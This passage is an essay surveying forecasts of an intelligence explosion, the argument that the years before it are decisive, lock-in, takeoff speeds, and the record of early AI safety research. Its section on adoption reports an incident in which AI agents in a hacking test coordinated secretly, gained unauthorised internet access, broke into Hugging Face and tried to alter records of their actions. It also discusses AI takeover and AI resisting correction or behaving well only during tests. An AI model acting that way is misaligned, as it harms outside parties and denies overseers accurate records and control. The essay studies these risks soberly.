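| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
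| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. None of the dates in the table is for an intelligence explosion. The extrapolation to months-long projects comes closest, but AI could do such projects without accelerating progress if each advance were hard enough to find.

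For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere about the explosion itself. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI at an increasing pace, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. This is stricter than Chan and colleagues' definition, which allows humans to stay involved.

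Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Participants disagreed about when this would happen, and 16 of the interviews contained some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. By contrast, Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion. Opinion has probably shifted since then, but these interviews can't show by how much. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found many of the 25 who accepted through papers and workshops on closely related subjects or through personal contacts. One person developed the coding scheme, and an AI model helped sort the answers.

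### Why the dates differ by decades

Part of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations, and the median answers were 69 years apart, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Few people can have a settled view of the date if the wording changes their answer that much. The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are only four years apart, but the question with the later forecast requires a robot.

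Forecasters also extrapolate from different parts of the same trend. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that if METR's time-horizon trend held, "you can put it on a calendar". He thought AI might need another five doublings to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. Counting from September 2025, five doublings would take until August 2028 at the older rate of one every seven months, or until May 2027 at the recent rate of one every four months. A forecaster who suspects that the recent rate is temporary will therefore give a later date based on the same measurements. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its April 2026 update.

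The largest disagreement is about what will remain to be done once AI reaches the time horizons that the trend predicts. Most of the company researchers interviewed saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One professor, who agreed with the company researchers, described AI research as an enormous search through possible settings and saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student took the opposing view that groundbreaking ideas are different, since even experts can't tell in advance which ones will matter. Fifteen participants made some similar distinction between having good ideas and carrying them out. Someone who thinks research is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas would see longer time horizons as progress on carrying them out, which is the easier part.

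People's workplaces influence which evidence they find convincing. Company researchers had seen earlier objections turn out to be false, one of them said, and their employers encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises; one said that raising the subject could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". Neither group is neutral, and companies also have investors to impress and are more likely to attract people who already believe in rapid progress. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to shift the later predictions to earlier dates, though a weaker one for anyone who doubts that benchmarks measure the missing abilities.

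### What a missed date counts against

Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so Good was wrong about the date. He also claimed that if such a machine existed, it could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The missed date does not test that claim. It would be weakened if AI took over AI research and progress then failed to accelerate, but nobody has yet been in a position to observe that.

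The missed dates are strong evidence against predicting AI's arrival from hardware trends or from an expert's feeling that it is about twenty years away. They also slightly weaken Chalmers's first premise, that human-level AI will come before long, although he allowed centuries for it. Sceptics have been wrong too, Allen and Greaves about what AI would require and Brooks about what deep learning could do, but their errors do not show that returns to research are high enough for an explosion.

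## Why the time before an intelligence explosion might be decisive

Nobody can reliably date an intelligence explosion, and it may never happen. Many people who take it seriously still think that the years before it matter far more than ordinary years. This critical-window argument needs more than the claim that machines will improve machines. It has five premises:

1. An intelligence explosion is likely enough to be worth planning for.
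2. It would move too fast for human institutions to keep up.
3. What holds when it starts, such as the goals of the leading AI systems or the distribution of power, would persist for a long time.
4. People can affect these starting conditions beforehand.
5. Few people are trying to.

If all five premises are true, extra work before the explosion should achieve more than the same work at almost any other time. The argument goes wrong in different ways depending on which premise is false.

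| False premise | Conclusion that fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Likely enough | There is something unusual to prepare for | The ordinary reasons to govern AI |
| 2. Too fast | People have to act beforehand | They could respond as events unfolded |
| 3. Persistence | The period is decisive | It is dangerous, but later generations could repair mistakes |
| 4. Influence | People can use the period | The outcome is decided then, but not by anyone's efforts |
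| 5. Neglect | One more person makes a large difference | The period is still decisive |

The first premise can hold even if an explosion is improbable. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and judging by the evidence on returns to research, an explosion is much more likely than a fire in any given house this year. The fourth premise, about tractability, depends on what early work can achieve.

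The fifth premise is less true than it used to be. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that almost nobody was paying serious attention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse still found it remarkable how few important decision-makers had woken up to the possibility. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. But they consider society unprepared relative to the stakes, and they want heads of government to treat preparation as urgent.

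### A rule that takes a year

If AI progresses at ten times today's pace, a rule that takes one year to write, debate and bring into force will take effect after what would now be ten years of progress. It would be as if legislators had started writing a rule in 2016, the year the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it had first applied to the systems of 2026.

The pace would rise to that level gradually, however, taking about 17 months in Chan and colleagues' worked example. In the first 12 months, software improves by about as much as it would in a year and a half at today's pace. A government that began writing a rule on the first day would be only slightly behind when it finished. If it began five months later, it would finish with progress running at about ten times today's pace, and AI would have made nearly three years' progress in the meantime. In this example, the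 critical window stays open after the explosion begins, but a government that notices the explosion a few months late falls much further behind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining that everything between 1925 and 2025 had happened ten times as fast. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

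The danger comes from the things that don't speed up with technology. If people also thought and acted ten times as fast, history would simply run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which technology develops at its actual historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Defences can lag behind threats for the same reason. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject vaccines. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI, but organisations could still be slow to install fixes.

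Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself mean that the rest of the world changes rapidly. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to connect the two by adding up the research effort of people and AI systems. They estimate that AI effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total would grow at close to the AI rate. In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

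They accept that experiments, equipment and manual work would slow this down, but they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not unless there is a collective decision to slow AI. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly while medicine didn't advance at all. This is a weaker reply to Charles Jones's point about weak links, because a world with a century of new mathematics and no new medicine or factories would not have changed as much as the world did between 1925 and 2025. But the speed premise doesn't require every field to accelerate, since rapid progress in hacking, persuasion and the design of pathogens would be enough to overwhelm most institutions.

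The premise also treats institutions as fixed, although AI could make them faster. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that help governments with policy, and say that AI might speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. They also allow that AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time.

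### What could last through an explosion

The second and third premises are in tension. If an explosion would transform nearly everything, it is odd to expect the conditions at its start to survive. Those conditions could survive only if they controlled the change, as the goals of a dominant AI or the leaders of a dominant state would.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one way this could happen. He defines a project as having a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project that used this advantage to suppress its rivals could form a singleton, his term for a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions. That agency might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom thought the outcome depended mainly on whether the leading project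 could finish its takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, before the next project started its own.

Whoever gains such an advantage may not use it. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did and did not take over the world. Its leaders might have failed if they had tried, but they also had reasons not to try, including the views of their own voters and soldiers.

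Loyal machines could remove some of these reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them, and that an automated army and bureaucracy would end this dependence. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. They add that a rival who sees such a lead coming might attack first.

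In the past, death, rebellion and changes of mind have eventually brought down every regime. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove these causes of change. An AI could preserve a detailed set of values and apply them to new cases, whereas a constitution preserves only words, which later judges can reinterpret. The AI also would not age or need a successor.

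Digital storage also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of the AI that embodies its values, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. Once a year it compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. The values are lost only if at least three copies become corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. With 21 copies, the chance of losing the values in a million years is less than one in ten billion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. They would not hold if the copies shared a design flaw or if someone tampered with the comparison.

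An institution that preserved its values perfectly could still be overthrown, so it would also need AI systems able to enforce those values and enough power to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that AGI would make it technically possible for institutions to pursue almost any set of values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This conclusion doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and it depends on people having learned how to give an AI the values they intend.

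Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, considered lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later wrote *AGI and lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman. That paper defends the claim more carefully, though no one can test a prediction about the next million years.

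The window argument requires only that later change become much harder or more expensive. For example, early technical protocols and laws still shape the internet decades later, although nobody has the power to enforce them forever. This milder persistence is much more plausible, but it also makes the period before an explosion less special, because many other periods have left similar legacies.

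### Why not wait for better machines

An obvious reply to the window argument is that people should focus on making the first superintelligent machines trustworthy and leave everything else to them. If the machines turn out badly, no other preparation will matter, and if they turn out well, they will solve the remaining problems better than people can. Good had a similar idea when he hoped for a machine that would explain how to control it.

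MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see little reason for most people to prepare now for advanced nanotechnology. But they give several reasons why work on other problems can't be delayed.

Some problems may arise before there is AI that could solve them. For example, a group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not simply restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably come before a takeover by AI itself, since it would be easier for an AI to help powerful people seize control than to seize it without their help.

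Other opportunities disappear because preparation is slow. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, and officials can take years to learn enough to judge advice from an AI. Elections held and appointments made beforehand determine who is in charge when events speed up. Researchers at AI companies can now influence their employers by refusing to do certain work, but they would lose most of this power once machines could replace them.

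A third group of opportunities depends on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose two countries would each rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources than a 20% chance of all of them. This is reasonable, because the first 20% would meet most of a country's needs. Both therefore gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share. Once one has won, it no longer has this reason to agree.

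This is the cleverest of the reasons but perhaps the least secure. Nobody can force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to keep its promise, and the promise matters less if the winner has no such advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very hard. They suggest AI could eventually help, perhaps by enforcing a treaty that both sides had programmed into their automated armies. But that technology may not exist until the opportunity has passed.

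Even an excellent machine adviser would leave people with choices to make. It might flatter politicians or challenge their assumptions, and serve a few company leaders or the whole public. Officials might ignore its advice, as they often ignore impartial human experts. Work done before an intelligence explosion could affect all of these outcomes, even if it solved none of the problems the machine would later face.

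The case against waiting is therefore strongest for the distribution of power and for slow institutions, and weaker for problems that could safely stay unsolved for a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest postponing some problems. For instance, countries could agree not to send probes to other stars for now, so that people would have time to get good advice before dividing up the galaxy.

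### One leader or many

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single project could grow from obscurity to world domination. Yudkowsky thought it could. He expected a small team to find the right design, and the AI would then improve itself using abilities that no rival had. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small advances made in different places. Companies would copy, buy and sell these advances, so the whole economy would speed up together, as it had after farming began and again after the Industrial Revolution.

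Part of the disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky put most weight on its basic design, and doubted that parts of one AI would be much use in another. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge and tools, which he thought no single project could produce faster than everyone else combined. Each was partly right about modern AI. A single general design turned out to work for writing, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But it needed huge quantities of human text and computing power, and several companies have stayed close to each other in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download lag only four months behind the best private ones.

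If Hanson is right, no single set of starting conditions would decide everything. Many groups would shape AI over a longer period, and a group that missed one chance would probably get another. Competition would also make lock-in harder, because no group could protect its values from its rivals. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that competing groups might hand over more and more decisions to machines, until people had lost things they valued without anyone choosing to give them up.

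Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed the inference that gradual progress leads to a balance of power. He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At that speed, a one-year lead equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Similarly, if AI software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a company that is four months ahead has software about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. At ten times that pace, the same lead makes its software about 470 times as efficient.

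This calculation is weak because it holds the lead at four months. If rivals also copied ideas ten times as fast, the lead would shrink to 12 days and the gap in efficiency would be the same as today. Within months, Kokotajlo found an important flaw in one of his main arguments and published a corrected version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Whether the lead shrinks probably depends on how rivals catch up. Machines could help them reproduce a published method faster, but might help less with uncovering a method that a company kept secret. During an explosion, a company could use its best systems internally and release nothing. Hanson's argument relies on ideas leaking out, so it is weakest in that scenario, which is the one that worries Chan and colleagues most.

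### A gradual takeoff

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In the wording AI Impacts quotes, he extends the test to other periods, so an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling.

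World output now grows about 3% a year, so it takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in modern history. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano also expected incredibly powerful AI to follow very powerful AI within years, not decades.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. Yudkowsky's side answered that evolution made human brains only a few times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees did not. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so there was plenty of room for a sudden gain once that skill began to matter. AI companies, by contrast, try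 to make every model as useful as they can.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports Christiano's view. It defines a discontinuity as an advance well beyond what past progress would have led people to expect, and measures its size by how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate. Large discontinuities are extremely rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it considers the question open. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so anyone who accepts his view should still prepare for one.

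World output may also be a poor measure of how much time people have. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple model in which machines can do anything people can and their output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when machine output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year began, machine output was only a little over 1% of human output, so over those four years total output rose by 98%, just short of doubling. If machine output grew slightly more slowly, the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, so this world is on the border between his two categories. It could still look almost normal four years before machines produced as much as people.

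People might also lose the ability to change the outcome before any effect appeared in economic data. One reader commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested watching forecasting websites and the share prices of AI companies as well, since forecasters and investors might react before output rose.

A gradual takeoff would give people warnings and chances to experiment, and governments could learn from weaker systems before they had to deal with stronger ones. But the upheaval would also start sooner, because weaker systems would already be changing the world. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's model, in which the takeoff is gradual but steep. In the model, it takes about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and less than one more year to reach significantly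 superhuman AI. Those first three years could fit within a single American presidential term.

Christiano's view weakens the claim that everything depends on the state of the world on one particular day, because it implies several smaller windows instead of one. People would still need to prepare, and Christiano warned that they could easily fail to respond well within a few years unless they had prepared beforehand.

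### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the pace of AI's impact depends on adoption rather than invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because workers have to learn new skills, firms have to reorganise, and regulators require evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity substantially because factories had to change their layouts and how they organised work to benefit from electric motors.

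*AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has special significance, that building AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. It also objects to comparisons between AGI and nuclear weapons, on the grounds that these lead to wrong predictions and harmful policies. On this view, the second premise of the window argument is false. Institutions would have decades to adapt, partly because they would control how quickly AI spread.

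The history of electricity is good evidence about how hospitals, schools and most businesses will adopt AI. It is less relevant to an AI company that uses its own models for research, because that company doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt anything. Chan and colleagues stress that such a company could automate much of its research before outsiders noticed.

Some harmful uses don't have to wait for adoption either. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents were taking a test of hacking skill, supposedly isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. None of this required Hugging Face to adopt the agents. OpenAI was able to stop them, so the incident was a long way from a lasting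 loss of control.

Slow adoption could make one part of the problem worse, because a company whose internal AI improved quickly would gain power relative to governments and rival firms that took years to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that capability isn't power, and that a company with highly capable AI would still need factories, customers and legal permission to change the world. They are probably right about most economic change, but their argument is less reassuring about computer attacks or the seizure of a government that already has an army.

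### A low prior for any one century

MacAskill once made one of the best-known arguments against the view that the present is decisive. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), he asked which period is the most influential, meaning the one in which an altruist who cares about the long-term future would most want extra resources for direct work. His first argument was that there are a great many candidates. If humanity lasts for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10,000 centuries, so before looking at any evidence, a person should give the present century about a one-in-10,000 chance of being the most influential.

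Evidence could raise this figure, but it would have to be very strong. Evidence 1,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in another one would raise it to only about 9%. MacAskill doubted that arguments about AI were strong enough, especially since people have often thought they lived at a turning point.

His second argument was that influence has tended to grow as people have learned more. An altruist in 1600 who wanted to improve the far future would have had little idea how to do it. If people in 2200 will understand the world much better than people do now, it may be wiser to save money and knowledge for them.

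Toby Ord answered that the starting probabilities shouldn't be equal. Humanity can go extinct or become locked in only once, so an earlier period is more likely to be decisive. For example, if each century has a 1% chance of settling the future for good, provided no earlier century has done so, then the first century has a 1% chance of being the decisive one and the thousandth has a chance of about one in two million.

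The present is also unusual regardless of any predictions about AI. If the world economy kept growing at only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10^86 times as large, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at anything like the present rate can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, and people living during it have some reason to think their time is special.

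Neither reply shows that this century is the most influential, but the window argument doesn't require that. If the period before an explosion were only the hundredth most influential in history, it could still be a much better time to act than the decades just after it. MacAskill's later work fits this reading. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare now without claiming that no other time matters more. His argument about saving is also weaker if the window may close, because a fund that earns interest until 2200 can't change decisions that became irreversible in 2035.

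### After the perilous period

Some writers believe that humanity is passing through a short period of great danger and that it will be safe for a very long time if it survives. Thorstad questions this in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). He starts from a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

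V = v(1 − r) / r

If people remove a fraction *f* of the risk in the present century only, they raise this value by *fv*. The level of risk cancels out, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. This is because when risk is high, the people saved will soon face the same danger again.

The result changes if the risk falls to a lower level, *s*, after this century. The gain is then:

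gain = f · v · r / s

Take a risk of 20% in this century and a project that removes a tenth of it, so that the risk falls to 18%.

| Risk in each later century | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 200 centuries |

The largest claims about the importance of the present therefore depend on a steep and lasting fall in risk. Thorstad is not convinced by the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Settling other planets, for instance, might protect humanity from an asteroid but would do less against a hostile AI that could follow people there.

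One reply is that people become more careful as they grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that rising incomes make war less likely and lead societies to spend more on safety. But they also expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, so a rich world might go through a dangerous period before it became safe.

The possibility of lock-in is a more direct reply. An institution that could preserve itself for millions of years could presumably also stop anyone from building a weapon that would end civilisation. In that case, risk might fall steeply after an explosion, and the starting conditions would matter enormously. This reply assumes both that an intelligence explosion succeeds and that a stable order follows, and Thorstad doubts the first. It also means accepting a concentration of power that many people would consider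 a catastrophe in itself.

Someone who rejects the idea of a perilous period can still accept a more modest version of the window argument. In the first row of the table, the project is worth a tenth of a century, which is ten years of life for everyone on Earth. That would justify a great deal of work, but the project would not automatically take priority over other good causes.

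## Whether early design work can pay off

If a critical window exists, people can use it only if early work changes what happens later. The people who worked on the safety of advanced AI in the 2000s did not know what form it would take, and few of them expected the kind that companies later built. Their record is a useful test of how much anyone can do in advance.

### Ord on when to work

In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against a danger to humanity's survival does the most good. He wrote it for the Global Priorities Project, a research group that studied how to choose between good causes.

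His main reason for waiting is what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safe may later find that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who starts later knows more about the threat and wastes less effort.

Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. Skills last for the rest of a career. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. He was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays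 of a couple of years at most.

He thought it plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

Suppose, as an invented example, that research has logarithmic returns, so that every doubling of a field's size adds the same amount of progress. One more person in a field of *N* people then adds progress roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, so a year of work in a field of 50 is worth 100 times as much as a year in a field of 5,000. But if only one early project in 100 turns out to be relevant, and all the later ones are, the advantage disappears.

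Even the hundredfold advantage depends on treating each year's results separately. If the outcome depends instead on the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline, an extra year of work adds the same amount whenever it is done. For example, if 50 people work for ten years and then 5,000 people work for another ten, they do 50,500 person-years of work in total, and one more adds about 1/50,500 to the logarithm whether it comes at the beginning or the end. A reader's comment on Ord's essay made a similar point, that whoever makes the easy discoveries first leaves fewer for everyone else. Early research has special value only if it does something later research can't, such as redirecting the field, enlarging it or starting a series of steps that can't be rushed.

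Ord recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and leaving more of the specific research to the decades after. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Metaculus users now expect the first general AI system in 2032, so anyone who followed his schedule may have much less time for the specific research than he expected.

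He did allow for some early research, to find out whether the danger was credible and to make the subject respectable among academics. Another reader thought this understated the case, writing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, rather than the talkers drawn to people who only talk about doing research.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Nearsightedness is half of a problem that David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that people can change a technology most easily while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they see them, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have planned its streets around something other than the car, but nobody knew what a million cars would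 do to it.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. This advice suits AI better before an intelligence explosion than during one, when a technology might go from poorly understood to entrenched within months.

Unlike the city planners, AI developers build weaker systems before stronger ones, so they can study deception or disobedience in a system that can't do lasting harm. How much this helps depends on whether stronger systems fail in the same ways.

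### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, had committed itself to early work more fully than anyone else. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published an exchange about this between its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Institute. Tallinn wanted more research on tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his objection.

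In 2012 Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Institute. Some of its work, he wrote, seemed "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He also considered it possible that less general AI tools would come first and improve people's ability to prepare so much that any earlier theory became useless.

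He also doubted that a theory of Friendliness would be safe to rely on. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for its design, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he thought the chance of disaster from switching the machine on would exceed 90%. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps is an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. He thought a very intelligent system could work the same way, and could then help people solve the problem of Friendliness.

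Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, agreed with many of Karnofsky's criticisms but not with his prediction that its work would prove irrelevant. He said the Institute wanted to train experts rather than commit to one theory, and that part of their expertise would be judging which research was likely to stay relevant. He also thought tools would not solve the problem for long. Agents, which act on their own conclusions, are more useful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He argued against waiting, since some problems might need mathematical breakthroughs that take a long time.

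Karnofsky replied that a broad mission needs stronger evidence that the team is exceptional. Donors can check whether a group has solved a stated problem, but checking whether it has become expert at whatever will matter later is much harder. His reply was fair, because almost no result could have shown that the Institute had failed at its broader aim.

Muehlhauser turned out to be right about agents. Companies have turned their language models into agents because customers and researchers want the models to do work as well as describe it. Karnofsky was right that developers would learn by trial and error on weaker systems rather than rely on a proof to launch one all-powerful machine.

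Karnofsky later took the danger much more seriously. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI as one of the three. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, possibly including the difference between tools and agents, but he dropped that assumption as he got to know the field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called work on these risks an outstanding cause for donors, with "reasonable tractability".

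This did not mean Karnofsky had accepted MIRI's approach. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), the foundation's advisers agreed that MIRI's theoretical work would probably not help if deep learning produced transformative AI by about 2036. The foundation gave MIRI money anyway, and later granted it another $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

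### What survived the turn to neural networks

The Institute's early research was mostly about abstract questions of goals and reasoning. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) considered the proposal to program an AI to pursue what people want before it improves itself beyond human control. They used evidence from psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. They recommended building on theories of ideal preference, which concern what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

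Other work was more mathematical. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. Paul Christiano was developing a result from a November 2012 workshop about how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those probabilities.

Little of this has helped anyone train a modern AI system. A programmer can't write a goal into a language model, because training adjusts billions of numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows. The models have also learned a lot about human values from ordinary text, so the need to specify those values by hand is now much less of an obstacle. The harder problem is getting a model to act on what it has learned. Yudkowsky says he always expected an intelligent machine to understand human values and doubted only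 that it would care about them.

| Early idea | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A small team writes a seed AI that redesigns itself | Large companies trained neural networks on huge amounts of data and compute |
| Programmers specify human values in the AI's goal system | Models learn about values from text; making them act on those values reliably is still unsolved |
| A mathematical theory of ideal reasoning guides the design | Little use so far in training neural networks |
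| An AI may resist correction or behave well only during tests | Researchers now test models for both |
| Tripwires shut down an AI that misbehaves | Companies run automated monitors on their agents, though these are not always hidden |

The ideas in the last two rows lasted because they do not depend on how the machine works inside. An AI of almost any design might resist correction, and people can watch its behaviour without understanding what produces it. Their survival partly supports Muehlhauser's claim that experts could find research that would stay relevant, although the Institute spent much of its effort on work that did not.

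The Institute probably had more influence by getting people interested in the subject. Christiano later helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, which companies used to turn language models into usable assistants. He might have done this without the workshops.

Some of this influence also worked against the Institute's aims. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up general AI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is not a neutral witness, but if he is even partly right, the early warnings helped to shorten the time before any intelligence explosion. Ord's estimate that early growth might be worth ten times as much depends on the people it attracts working to reduce the danger.

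MIRI changed its approach several times. MIRI (2016) described a machine-learning agenda alongside its older theoretical one. In 2017 it began a new research programme, much of which it kept private, and in December 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and moved its main effort to policy and public communication.

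That is a bleak verdict from an organisation that had spent two decades on the problem. But MIRI was judging whether research would make superintelligent machines safe before anyone built them, a much higher standard than whether early work was worth the effort. By the lower standard, early work has a mixed record. Its direct technical results have been little use so far, a few of its general ideas have proved valuable, and its effect on the field's growth was large but partly unwelcome.

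### Overpopulation on Mars

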